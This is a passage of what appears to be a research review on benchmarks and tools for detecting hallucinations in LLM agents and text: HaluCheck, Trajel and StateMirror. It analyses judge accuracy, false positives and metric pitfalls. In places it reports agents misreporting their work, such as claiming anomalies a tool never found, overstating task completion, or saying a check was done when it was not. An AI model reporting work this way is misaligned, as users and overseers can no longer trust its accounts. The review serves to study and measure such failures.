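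### How the judges did

Half of the cases in each test set are hallucinated, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results for seven of the 14 models:

| Judge | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Agents, English | Agents, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 84.4% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 77.6% | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.1% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 63.4% | 70.7% | 50.9% |
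| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5% | 59.5% | 70.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 66.6% | 54.9% |

The best score on agent trajectories was 72.36% in English, by GPT-5.4, and 64.55% in Chinese, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best scores on text were higher, which fits Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that trajectories are harder to judge, but at least eight of the 14 models did better on English trajectories than on English text. Judging text requires knowing the facts, whereas much of the evidence of an agent's error is in the trajectory. This may help weaker models, which know less.

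On Chinese agent trajectories, eight of the 14 models scored within one point of 50%. These trajectories are not translations of the English ones and come partly from other sources, so the drop may have more to do with the material than with the language. Invalid planted errors can't explain the drop, since they would lower a perfect judge's score by only about eight points. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, which means it flagged sound trajectories more often than hallucinated ones. This may be because the LLM that planted the errors also tidied up some clumsy original trajectories.

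A judge that gives every case the same label also scores exactly 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Tencent's HY3-Preview both scored 50.00% on the Chinese trajectories and never answered "uncertain". Both probably flagged every case, or nearly every case. Neither can have passed every case, because both have scores for finding the root step, which count only hallucinated trajectories that the judge flagged. Those scores are 50.10% and 51.00%, which match flagging all 1,000 hallucinated trajectories and finding the root step in 501 and 510 of them.

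The other judges also seem prone to false positives. On average they caught between 76% and 86% of hallucinated trajectories, depending on how subtle the error was. If that average covers both languages, as seems likely, their mean accuracy of 59% implies that they also flagged about 61% of sound trajectories. If it covers only English, where they were more accurate, the figure is still about 44%. With a recall of 80%, a false positive rate of 61% and a base rate of 2%, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct, compared with 2% if trajectories were picked at random.

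*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how high recall can mislead. Mohammadi gave judges 400 customer-service trajectories, 300 of them with planted faults. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400, which gave it a recall of 99% and an F1 of 0.85, although it could not tell faulty trajectories from sound ones. Mohammadi recommends taking the share of faulty versions that a judge flags and subtracting the share of their sound originals that it flags. HaluCheck's test sets never include both versions of a case, but they are balanced, so a similar difference can be calculated from accuracy. For GPT-5.4, it is about 45 percentage points on English trajectories and one point on Chinese ones.

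### Judges that are never unsure

On text, many judges often answered "uncertain". Given English descriptions of invented things, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time and flagged the rest, so it never accepted an invention as real. Its recall was only 53% because each "uncertain" counted as half a correct answer. Qwen3-8B had a recall of 96%, although it accepted 3% of the inventions as real. This set contains no genuine passages, so a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

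The judges almost stopped using the option on agent trajectories. No model chose it in more than 2.2% of cases, and 12 of the 14 never chose it on the Chinese trajectories, where most of them did no better than guessing. An operator therefore couldn't use these answers to decide which trajectories a person should check.

Qiu and colleagues don't establish the cause. An unfamiliar name in a text is an obvious reason for doubt, while a trajectory contains most of what the judge needs and may provide no such signal. The prompt may also be partly responsible. In its only example of an "uncertain" case, an agent looks up a paper, is told that no such paper was found, and then describes where the paper was published and what it proposes. That is clearly a hallucination by the faithfulness standard, so the example gives the judge little guidance on when to answer "uncertain".

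### Reasoning, web search and training

Qiu and colleagues tested explicit reasoning on text only, running five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with and without "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking on, the models found and corrected more of the false details. This kind of reasoning helps a model use what it already knows. In one case, a passage linked Samsung's television service to the webOS operating system. The model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, and it caught the error, which it had missed with thinking off.

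It also made the models less likely to say "uncertain" about invented things. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found a similar effect in models answering questions. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5-mini's hallucination ratio rose by more than 15% when its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. Across the models tested, the additional hallucinations came mainly from questions the models had previously declined to answer.

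Liu and colleagues tested reasoning on agent trajectories in *AgentHallu* by switching on thinking for Qwen3-32B. Its F1 rose from 51.8% to 58.6%, but its accuracy in identifying the root step rose only from 21.2% to 23.5%. In HaluCheck's main test, the proprietary models that could reason did so at a medium setting, and most still scored close to 50% on the Chinese trajectories.

HaluCheck also tested web search on text only, with the same five models. Adding search results to the prompt improved detection, localization and correction, generally by more than reasoning did. The weaker models gained the most but could still do worse than the best models without search. Many of the texts are altered Wikipedia passages, so a search may well find the original, which would make the task easier than checking a claim nobody has written about. Search would probably help less with agent trajectories,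 because the judge can't look up online whether a private database returned 5 or 8.

The third remedy, fine-tuning, was the only one that Qiu and colleagues tried on agent trajectories as well as text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They used three training sets, for Chinese text, English text and English trajectories. Each had 2,500 hallucinated and 2,500 sound examples, none of which appeared in the test sets. The training prompts left out the "uncertain" option, so the models learned to always give a verdict.

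Fine-tuning improved detection, localization and correction on HaluCheck's own test sets. On outside benchmarks, scores rose for Chinese text but fell for English text and for agent trajectories. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the outside benchmarks contain different kinds of errors in more complex contexts. The outside agent benchmark, *AgentHallu*, counts a run as hallucinated if its final answer is wrong, which is a somewhat different task from the one the model was trained on, finding one unfaithful turn.

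Another likely reason is that the same three LLMs wrote the errors in HaluCheck's training and test sets, following the same instructions. A model can learn to recognize how those LLMs write errors, which wouldn't help it on other data. The outside English test also consisted of planted errors, since Qiu and colleagues had an LLM write wrong answers to questions from an older benchmark, HaluEval. It seems that changing how errors are planted can be enough to undo the gains. Belikova and Rykov say that, in general, more training on labelled examples often makes a detector more accurate on similar data but makes it transfer less well to other models, subjects and definitions. Internal probes have the same weakness.

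### Planted and natural errors

Qiu and colleagues accept that planted errors may differ from natural ones, but they argue that HaluCheck is still a useful proxy. To show this, they ran all 14 judges on natural hallucinations and compared the scores. The results support their argument well on text, where accuracy on HaluCheck correlated with accuracy on natural errors at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese.

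For agents, where *AgentHallu* served as the natural set, the correlation for accuracy was 0.17 and not statistically significant. With 14 judges, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.6. The correlations for recall (0.87) and F1 (0.69) were much higher, but a judge that flags nearly everything has high recall on any test set, and would get an F1 of 0.78 on *AgentHallu*, where 64% of runs are hallucinated. Those correlations may mostly show that judges quick to flag on one benchmark are quick to flag on the other. The two benchmarks also define hallucination differently, so the weak correlation for accuracy isn't necessarily due to planting the errors. There was no natural set for Chinese trajectories.

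A correlation can also be high even when planted errors are much easier to catch than natural ones, because it only measures how judges do relative to one another. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents that trace faults in data pipelines, compared planted faults with ten real incidents. The two sets shared no fault types, yet three models ranked in the same order on both. That is mildly reassuring about rankings, though three models would match by chance one time in six.

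Detectors can score very differently on planted and natural errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues report that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose errors came from an LLM told to hallucinate, but 66% to 69% on two sets of natural errors. Hallucinations are less common in the natural sets, which lowers F1, but the effect would be tiny for such an accurate detector. When they plotted a language model's internal representations of the answers, the prompted hallucinations were separate from the sound answers, while the natural ones were mixed in with them. Qiu and colleagues checked that their altered texts read about as fluently as the originals, but a detector can pick up on other signs that a text was altered.

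Mohammadi's experiment is closer to the agent case. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, told to check every step, flagged 44 of 50 runs in which he had made the agent stop too early. He then used the same model as the agent in 60 new runs. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all early stops, and the judge flagged only six. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if the matter was settled, a kind of early stop that Mohammadi's software never planted. The judge also flagged four of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, though it had flagged none of the 100 sound runs in the planted set. The numbers are small, and a model may be lenient towards its own work, but here the planted set made the judge look better both at catching errors and at passing sound runs.

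Training on planted errors can still be useful. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reviews of scientific papers, using a detailed catalogue of the mistakes reviewers make. A detector trained only on these errors found every hallucination that experts had marked in real reviews. This result measures recall, so it doesn't show how many sound statements the detector would flag. But it suggests that planted errors can prepare a detector for natural ones if they are modelled closely on the mistakes it will have to detect.

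### Why the root step is easier to find here

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the correct turn in 76% of the English trajectories it correctly flagged, whereas the best score in *AgentHallu* was 41.1%. Part of the gap arises because HaluCheck leaves out hallucinated trajectories that the judge missed, while *AgentHallu* counts them as failures. The HaluCheck average across all 14 models and both languages is about 63%, and it would fall to about 50% if misses counted as failures.

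HaluCheck's judges are also newer on the whole, but both papers tested Qwen3-32B. Among the trajectories it correctly flagged, it found the root in about 41% in *AgentHallu*, compared with 69% of the English and 60% of the Chinese ones in HaluCheck. So neither the counting method nor better models can explain the whole difference.

Case selection probably explains some of the rest. Liu and colleagues removed the easiest runs, while Qiu and colleagues kept only errors that three LLMs rated as well made. HaluCheck's trajectories are also at most 8,192 tokens long, and each has a single planted error at a known position, whereas several steps may be questionable in a natural run.

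How hard tool-use errors are to locate depends on which ones a benchmark includes. They were the hardest type to locate in *AgentHallu*, where many were missing calls. In HaluCheck, judges located them about as often as perception errors and more often than planning errors. A planted tool-use error changes something the agent did, such as the destination in a flight search, so the judge can find it by comparing the call with the user's request.

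## Trajel: which kinds of error a judge flags too often and which it misses

A judge's overall score doesn't show which kinds of error it catches. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, studied this with Trajel, a set of 225 agent runs on industrial maintenance questions. An LLM judge and a human reviewer each sorted the naturally occurring errors into five types. The judge flagged about half of the sound runs, most often for supposedly skipping or faking a step. It rarely recognized a faulty inference or a reference to something that never happened.

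The runs come from a simulated workplace described in *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It holds real sensor readings, failure records and work orders, mostly for chillers, the machines that cool water for data centers and other large buildings. Of the four specialist agents, one fetches sensor data, one links possible failures to sensors, one analyses readings over time and one deals with work orders. Another agent writes the final answer. Trajel covers 42 questions and six models, and the paper identifies the models only by number.

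### Five types of error

Badave and colleagues define a hallucination by what the agent had to go on. Let g be the thought or action in a step, E the observations from earlier steps, K the requirements of the task and a the agent taking the step. The step is hallucinated if

g ⊭ E, or g ⊭ K, or g ⊭ role(a)

Here g ⊨ X means that X contains or implies every claim in g, and that g obeys any rules in X. The symbol ⊭ means that this fails. The five types differ in how much of the run a detector has to see:

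| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What a detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The agent makes a claim that the data contradict | It reads 32°C and reports 52°C | The step and the true data |
| Referential | It refers to something absent from the earlier steps | It cites last week's readings, which no agent fetched | The earlier steps |
| Logical | Its conclusion doesn't follow, even from correct premises | It takes a normal reading as proof that a pump is failing | The earlier steps |
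| Procedural | It skips, reorders or fakes a required step | It says it checked for anomalies but never did | The earlier steps and the task's requirements |
| Scope | It acts outside its role | The sensor agent issues a maintenance plan | All of this, and each agent's role |

Procedural errors were the most common. The reviewers found them in 95 runs, factual errors in 65, scope errors in 49, logical errors in 21 and referential errors in 17. Nearly half of the hallucinated runs had more than one type of error.

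### An anomaly that no tool found

In one run, a user asks whether the water flow through Chiller 6's condenser showed any anomalies in the week of April 27, 2020. The sensor agent downloads the readings and confirms that the file includes the right sensor. The analysis agent then calls the anomaly detection tool, which returns nothing, not even an error message. The last agent answers that there were anomalies that week.

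Badave and colleagues label this run both procedural and factual. The procedural label is clearly right, because the agent reported a result from an analysis that produced none. The factual label is less certain, because their definition requires data that contradict the claim, and an empty result doesn't contradict it. The answer is unfaithful even if the chiller did have an anomaly that week and the agent guessed correctly.

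A user who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt it. A detector that saw the whole trajectory could notice the empty observation, a clue it wouldn't have if a command had reported success without doing anything. But the software stores the final answer in the observation field of the last step, so a detector that treated every observation as evidence would use the answer to support its own claim.

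Agents in this environment often overstate what they have done. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search 881 runs for failures that an existing list of failure types didn't cover. It noted 513, of which 122 were exaggerated claims of completion.

### Half of the sound runs flagged

For Trajel, the judge saw the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response. The reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run and found hallucinations in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels. Against their labels, the judge had a precision of 0.797, a recall of 0.922 and an F1 of 0.855.

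A recall of 0.922 means that the judge caught 141 of the 153 hallucinated runs and missed 12. A precision of 0.797 means that 36 of its 177 flags were wrong, so it flagged 51% of the 71 sound runs and passed the other 35.

The F1 looks good mainly because most of the runs were hallucinated. A detector that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.683 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.812. With the same error rates, about 17% of the judge's flags would be correct if 10% of runs were hallucinated, and fewer than 4% if 2% were.

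The same calculation for each model shows where the judge was useful:

| Agent's model | Hallucinated runs | Sound runs flagged | Judge's F1 | F1 if every run is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 17 | 34 of 42 | 4 of 8 | 0.899 | 0.895 |
| Model 16 | 12 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Model 12 | 30 of 42 | 5 of 12 | 0.871 | 0.833 |
| Model 6 | 22 of 42 | 6 of 20 | 0.857 | 0.688 |
| Model 7 | 28 of 41 | 7 of 13 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
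| Model 19 | 27 of 42 | 11 of 15 | 0.812 | 0.783 |

The judge's F1 was highest on Model 17, but flagging every run would have scored almost as well. The judge did much better than that baseline only on Model 6, which hallucinated least. On Model 19, it flagged 11 of 15 sound runs. Badave and colleagues suggest that scope errors confused it, since 18 of that model's hallucinated runs contained one. But any run with a scope error counts as hallucinated, so these errors can't directly explain why the judge flagged so many sound runs.

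### What it over-flagged and what it missed

The judge's mistakes look different for each type:

| Type | Judge and reviewer | Judge only (false positive) | Reviewer only (false negative) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 78 | 26 | 17 | 82% |
| Factual | 50 | 24 | 15 | 77% |
| Scope | 32 | 9 | 16 | 67% |
| Logical | 4 | 6 | 17 | 19% |
| Referential | 3 | 7 | 14 | 18% |

The judge produced the most false positives on procedural errors, but it was, if anything, less reliable on factual errors. A third of its factual labels were wrong, compared with a quarter of its procedural labels.

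Badave and colleagues also give counts for the 141 runs that both the judge and the reviewer flagged, so we can work out where the judge's mistakes fell. Of its 26 false procedural labels, 20 were on runs that the reviewer considered sound. The judge flagged 36 such runs in total, and it alleged a factual error in 12 of them and each of the other error types in 5.

Even when the judge missed a logical or referential error, it usually flagged the run for another error. It flagged 19 of the 21 runs with a logical error and 13 of the 17 with a referential one. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to hold back bad runs, but not for a developer trying to fix the agent, because the judge's labels point to the wrong problem. Even among the 141 runs flagged in both the judge's labels and the reference labels, the exact set of error types matched in only 82.

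### Honest failures and false memories

To explain the false positives, Badave and colleagues report that the judge frequently took simple repetition for hallucination and sometimes labelled a tool failure as a factual hallucination when the agent had only reported the error. They don't say how many of the 36 wrongly flagged runs each mistake accounts for. The reviewers counted a failure as a hallucination only if there was clear evidence that the agent had made something up, and they didn't count repetition or self-correction.

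Suppose the last agent in the chiller run had written that it couldn't answer the question because the anomaly tool returned nothing. That would have been the right response. A company that scored its agents using a judge with this tendency would penalize them for admitting failure, and the agent that invented an anomaly would score no worse.

The judge's prompt may partly explain these mistakes. Its examples of what is not a hallucination include an agent correctly reporting a limitation, but its definition of a procedural error includes stopping early. An agent that gives up after a tool failure fits both descriptions.

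The prompt may also explain some of the missed referential errors. Badave and colleagues define these as references to anything absent from the earlier steps, while the prompt describes them as references to "entities, systems, or tools that do not exist". Citing a made-up reading from a real sensor fits the first definition but not the second. The prompt also has no separate place for the tools' observations, so if the agent's "thinking" left them out, the judge could not check what the tools had returned.

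Badave and colleagues instead say that the judge did well on error types it could recognize from local evidence and badly on those that require reasoning across steps. But in their own taxonomy, procedural and scope errors need the most context, and the judge handled both far better than logical and referential errors. It seems more likely that the expected answer helped. In AssetOpsBench, it often lists the steps the agent should have taken, so the judge could use it as a checklist for procedural errors, but it wouldn't help much with a false memory of an earlier step. The samples are small, though, with only 21 logical and 17 referential errors.

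### How far the judge and the reviewers agreed

The judge and the reviewers gave the same overall verdict on 176 of 224 runs, or 78.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since both flagged most of the runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the reviewers had each labelled runs at random at their usual rates. The judge flagged 79.0% of the runs and the reviewers flagged 68.3%. By chance, both would flag a run 0.790 × 0.683 = 54.0% of the time and both would pass it 0.210 × 0.317 = 6.7% of the time, so p_e is 0.606. Kappa is then (0.786 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), which comes to 0.456 with unrounded inputs. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

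Kappa was between 0.595 and 0.656 for procedural, factual and scope errors, but only 0.211 for logical errors and 0.176 for referential errors.

A kappa of 0.456 usually counts as moderate agreement. Patel and colleagues found a similar kappa, 0.44, between GPT-4.1 and human experts on 40 AssetOpsBench tasks. They chose Llama 4 Maverick as their default judge because it agreed with the experts more closely.

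Only one person reviewed each run in Trajel, so its kappa doesn't measure how well people agree with one another. Some of the 36 false positives may be real hallucinations that the reviewer overlooked, and some of the low agreement on logical and referential errors may come from reviewers applying different standards. A second reviewer for every run would have helped separate the judge's mistakes from the reviewers'.

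The reviews were also not fully blind. Badave and colleagues write that the reviewers had no access to the judge's output, but under their detailed protocol, each reviewer's file included the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. Reviewers who glanced at it may have leaned towards the judge's view. If so, fully independent labels would agree even less.

### Classifiers trained on the trajectories

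Badave and colleagues also trained three classifiers on Trajel. The first uses BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, and its input is a single step. The second treats the earlier steps as a premise and the current step as a claim, and predicts whether the premise supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The third uses Longformer, a model built for long texts, and its input is the whole trajectory.

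| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one step | 0.548 | 0.639 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Premise and claim | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.689 |
| Longformer, whole run | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.533 | 0.599 |

All three have a much lower F1 than the judge, but the judge's AUROC is only 0.71, hardly better than the best classifier's 0.69. Because the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of sound runs it passed. Much of the apparent gap in F1 comes from how often the judge flags runs.

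It's hard to conclude much from the differences between the classifiers. Longformer's figures would fit a test set with just 13 hallucinated runs, of which it found 8. With so few cases, the ranking of two classifiers with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.69 could easily reverse in another test. The low precision is also strange, because 68% of the runs in the full dataset are hallucinated, so flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 68%. The test set probably had a different mix of sound and hallucinated runs, which makes it risky to compare these F1 scores with the judge's. The results do suggest that a couple of hundred labelled runs are too few to train a good detector this way.

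### The "clarity and justification" flag

The best predictor of hallucination in Trajel was a yes-or-no flag recording whether the agent explained and justified its answer clearly. It predicted hallucination better than the judge's verdict or a classifier did. The flag is one of a set that AssetOpsBench gives each run. Of the 213 runs with complete flags, 158 had a "no" for this one, and 149 of those were hallucinated. Of the 55 runs with a "yes", only 5 were hallucinated. Treating a "no" as a warning gives a recall of 97%, a false positive rate of 15% and an AUROC of 0.908.

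The 12 runs left out of this analysis don't explain the result. Their flags were incomplete, and the totals imply that the reviewers found no hallucination in any of them. Even if all 12 had lacked the clarity flag, the AUROC would still be 0.84.

Badave and colleagues describe the flags as lightweight signals available while the agent is working. They suggest that a harness might halt an agent when both the clarity flag and the result-verification flag are missing, since 97.1% of such runs were hallucinated. But according to their methods section, AssetOpsBench produces the flags at the end of the trajectory. A company could use them to hold back an answer, but by then the agent might already have issued a work order. It is unclear whether the flags would work on an unfinished run.

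The clarity flag is also not independent evidence, as an error code from a tool would be. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists clarity and hallucination among six scores that an LLM judge assigns. In the June 2025 version of *AssetOpsBench*, the judge gives both in the same reply. A judge that marks an answer as invented is unlikely to mark it as well justified too. In one example from the live platform, an agent's totals over 11 test questions were 9 for clarity and 2 for hallucination. These add up to 11, as they would if the two scores were always opposites, but the totals don't show whether any question received both.

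If the clarity flag were just the hallucination verdict reversed, though, it should have done about as well as the Trajel judge's verdict, but it did far better (0.908 against 0.71). The two may come from different models or prompts. Judges may also be more consistent when deciding whether an answer is justified than when deciding whether it is a hallucination. *AssetOpsBench-Live* lists the subjectivity of the hallucination score as a problem for future work. The reviewers' files may also have included the flags along with the verdict, and this may have influenced their labels.

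### The expected answer

The AssetOpsBench judge is also given the expected answer, which should help it recognize failed runs. This is an advantage in Trajel because hallucination and task failure almost coincide. By AssetOpsBench's own flag for task completion, agents failed in 170 of the 213 runs, and 153 of those runs contained hallucinations, compared with only 1 of the 43 successful runs. A detector that flagged every failure without looking for hallucinations would have an AUROC of 0.853.

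Two questions in AssetOpsBench show how much a judge can learn from the expected answer. One asks for the predicted energy use of Chiller 9 in the week of April 27, 2020. The correct response is that no forecast is possible, because the chiller was switched off and drew no power from April 20 to 25. The other asks for a forecast for the following week, based on data from the week of April 27. Here the agent should recover from some initial errors and produce the forecast. Without the expected answers, the judge would have to examine the sensor data to work out that reporting insufficient data is correct only for the first question.

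A deployed detector doesn't have the correct answer to check against. Chen and colleagues' judge found fewer failing steps without the correct answer. Badave and colleagues only ran their judge with it, so it is unclear how much of the judge's recall, or of the clarity flag's accuracy, would remain in deployment.

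## StateMirror: checking a coding agent's tool calls against the real files

The judge in Trajel worked from text alone, and even a careful judge can't catch some errors that way. For example, when a coding agent tries to open a file, its earlier steps may not show whether the file exists, but a program with access to the folder can check in milliseconds.

StateMirror (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is a program that examines each of a coding agent's tool calls just before the harness runs it and flags the call if it relies on something that doesn't exist. In the paper's test, it did far better than three LLM judges. But the judges had no access to the files, and more than half of the calls in the test were hallucinated, so the scores need adjusting before they show how StateMirror would do in ordinary use.

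### What a tool call takes for granted

A command that runs a script assumes that the script exists. A line of code that loads a function from a package assumes that the package is installed and contains that function. Shan and colleagues call a tool call hallucinated if at least one such assumption is false at the moment of the call. Write a for the call, s for the state of the environment just before it, φ(a) for the assumptions that the call makes, and ψ(p, s) for whether assumption p holds in that state. The false assumptions are then

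H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

and the call is hallucinated if this set is not empty.

This standard measures factuality against the agent's own workspace, so an agent that guesses a file path correctly passes, while one that trusts an outdated instruction file and tries to open a deleted script fails. The definition also covers some calls that are hardly inventions. For example, programmers often load a package to find out whether it is installed, but if an agent does the same and the package is missing, the call counts as a hallucination.

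StateMirror first converts the tool call to a standard form and, if the call runs a Python script, adds the script's source code. It then parses the commands and code to extract the call's assumptions, and tests each one against the live repository (the project's folder of code) without changing anything. If any assumption is false, StateMirror flags the call with a warning that identifies it. StateMirror uses no language model, and the median check takes 1.5 milliseconds.

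In one example, an agent proposes a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`, which loads something named DVC from a package named dvc. StateMirror extracts two assumptions, that the package dvc can be loaded and that it offers the name DVC. The first is true because the package exists, but the second is false because the file that determines what the package offers neither defines DVC nor passes it on from another file. StateMirror flags the call, which would otherwise have failed with an import error. A reader who didn't know the package would have no reason to object to the line.

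StateMirror is designed to reduce false positives, though this increases false negatives. If it can't determine from the code what a call assumes, for example because the program works out a file name while running, it doesn't check that assumption. If a check is inconclusive, it lets the assumption pass.

### The test on 2,508 actions

To build a test set, Shan and colleagues searched the public records of failed runs by four coding agents for error messages and other signs that an action had gone wrong. Human annotators decided which of these actions were hallucinated calls. Of the 2,508 actions in the final set, 1,401 are hallucinated and 1,107 are sound. A sound action may still have failed, but for a reason other than hallucination. For each action, the researchers replayed the agent's earlier edits to restore the files to their state just before it.

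They also removed 167 candidates whose supposedly false assumption turned out to be true in the restored files. That is sensible if the annotators were wrong about these cases, but the filter resembles StateMirror's own check, so it may have removed some real hallucinations that StateMirror would have missed. If all 167 were such hallucinations, StateMirror's recall would be 64% instead of 72%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound calls flagged |
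|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 64 (6%) |
| Action-only | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 995 (90%) |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 330 (30%) |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 427 (39%) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 185 (17%) |

The last three are LLM judges from Alibaba, OpenAI and Moonshot. "Action-only" is StateMirror without the checking. It extracts a call's assumptions and marks them all false, so it flags any call in which it finds an assumption.

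### How flagging nearly everything beat the judges

The action-only baseline flagged 2,366 of the 2,508 actions, so it is useless as a detector. It still had a higher F1 than every judge.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives aren't in the formula, so a detector gets no direct credit for passing sound calls. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to score LLM judges, treats this as F1's most serious fault, because a judge that does well on positives and badly on negatives can still score highly.

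A detector that flags a random share q of all calls has precision equal to the base rate π and recall equal to q, so its F1 is 2πq / (π + q). F1 rises with q, so it is highest, at 2π / (1 + π), when the detector flags every call. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves the general result. In this test π is 0.559, so flagging every call would score 0.717, and the action-only baseline scores barely more. All the judges score below 0.717, although each can tell hallucinated calls from sound ones to some extent.

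Mohammadi's measure, the share of faulty cases flagged minus the share of sound cases flagged, ranks the detectors more sensibly. StateMirror scores 66 percentage points, followed by Kimi K3 (28), Qwen3.7 Plus (24), Codex 5.6 Sol (16) and the action-only baseline (8). Kimi K3 has the lowest F1 but is the best judge by this measure because it flags the fewest sound calls.

### Did the judges lack judgment or access?

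The judges received a condensed description of the repository, a summary of the agent's earlier edits, and the proposed action. Unlike StateMirror, they could not open files or list folders.

Suppose the description mentions that the dvc package exists but not what it contains. In one version of the repository the package contains DVC, and in another it doesn't. The judge gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. More generally, if a share q of the calls that look alike to a judge are hallucinated, then no judge, however intelligent, can classify more than a share max(q, 1 − q) of them correctly. It can only learn which kinds of call tend to fail. A probe of the agent's internal activity has the same limit, because it might show that the agent is guessing but not whether the guess is right. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation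 for the judges' poor results on tool-use errors in *AgentHallu*.

Codex 5.6 Sol used about ten times as many tokens as either of the other judges and did no better, as one would expect if the judges lacked information. Comparing StateMirror with the action-only baseline gives more direct evidence. Both extract the same assumptions, but only StateMirror checks them against the files. That check cut false positives from 995 to 64, but it also removed 360 of the baseline's 1,371 correct flags.

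That shows how much access helps a mechanical checker, but Shan and colleagues didn't test an LLM judge with the same access. Other researchers have tested judges that use tools to gather their own evidence. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes these from judges that only read what they are given. None of these experiments is about hallucinated tool calls, but several compare the same model with and without access.

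*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of judges with and without tools. The judges decided whether agents had succeeded at tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office software. With tools, the F1 of GPT-5-mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The gain was largest on presentation slides (45 to 76 for GPT-5-mini) and very small on databases (66 to 67). Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 take more turns with the tools kept improving its scores, but more reasoning did not reliably help either model. The judges with tools still made many mistakes. For comparison, a judge that approved every run would have an F1 of 67 if half of the runs were successful.

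A judge that can read the real files also has to use that access. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether 200 proposed bug fixes would pass the same tests as the correct fix. It was right 86% of the time when it saw only the problem and the two fixes, 87% when it could also explore the repository, and 93% when it could explore the repository and the prompt required it to back each claim with evidence from the code. In one case, a proposed fix used a function named format, and the judge assumed this was Python's standard function, which would have worked. Under the stricter prompt, it searched the file and found that the project defined its own format function, which would crash. The stricter prompt might also have helped without access to the repository, but Ugare and Chandra did not test that combination.

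Training a detector can help as much as giving it access to the repository. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explore a repository and judge bug fixes. On one benchmark its AUROC was 0.81, against 0.76 for GPT-5.4, which could not explore the repository. The small model still reached 0.78 without exploring, so training accounts for roughly half of its lead.

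Access can even cause false positives if a judge misreads what it finds. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to bibliographic databases, it caught 13 percentage points more of the false references, but it also flagged almost 7 points more of the genuine ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. StateMirror's job is much easier than checking references, because it can conclude that a file doesn't exist if it is missing from the folder, while a paper missing from a database may still exist. StateMirror also does not flag a call when its checks are inconclusive.

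Sometimes the judge checks relevant evidence but can't see all of it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an LLM judge that could call up screenshots of an agent's work agreed with human reviewers on 95 of 120 tasks. Hand-written programs that directly read the software's state agreed with them on 113. Some of the evidence was in logs or intermediate files that were not on the screen.

Access therefore probably explains much of the gap between StateMirror and the judges, though a judge with access could still fail to look something up. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems in code, with fewer false alarms, when it could explore the repository and run code. Settling the question for tool calls would require running the judges on the same 2,508 actions with permission to read the files.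 The judges would still be slow, since even without tools the median judge took 14 to 18 seconds per call.

### StateMirror's own mistakes

StateMirror missed 390 of the 1,401 hallucinated calls. Its recall was similar for the three common kinds of assumption:

| Assumption about | Example of a false one | Hallucinated calls | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages and names in code | The dvc package offers DVC | 1,028 | 747 (73%) |
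| Files and folders | The script reproduce.py is in the current folder | 311 | 229 (74%) |
| The harness's own tools | A search command accepts a range of lines | 49 | 34 (69%) |
| The wider environment | A suitable version of a program is installed | 13 | 1 (8%) |

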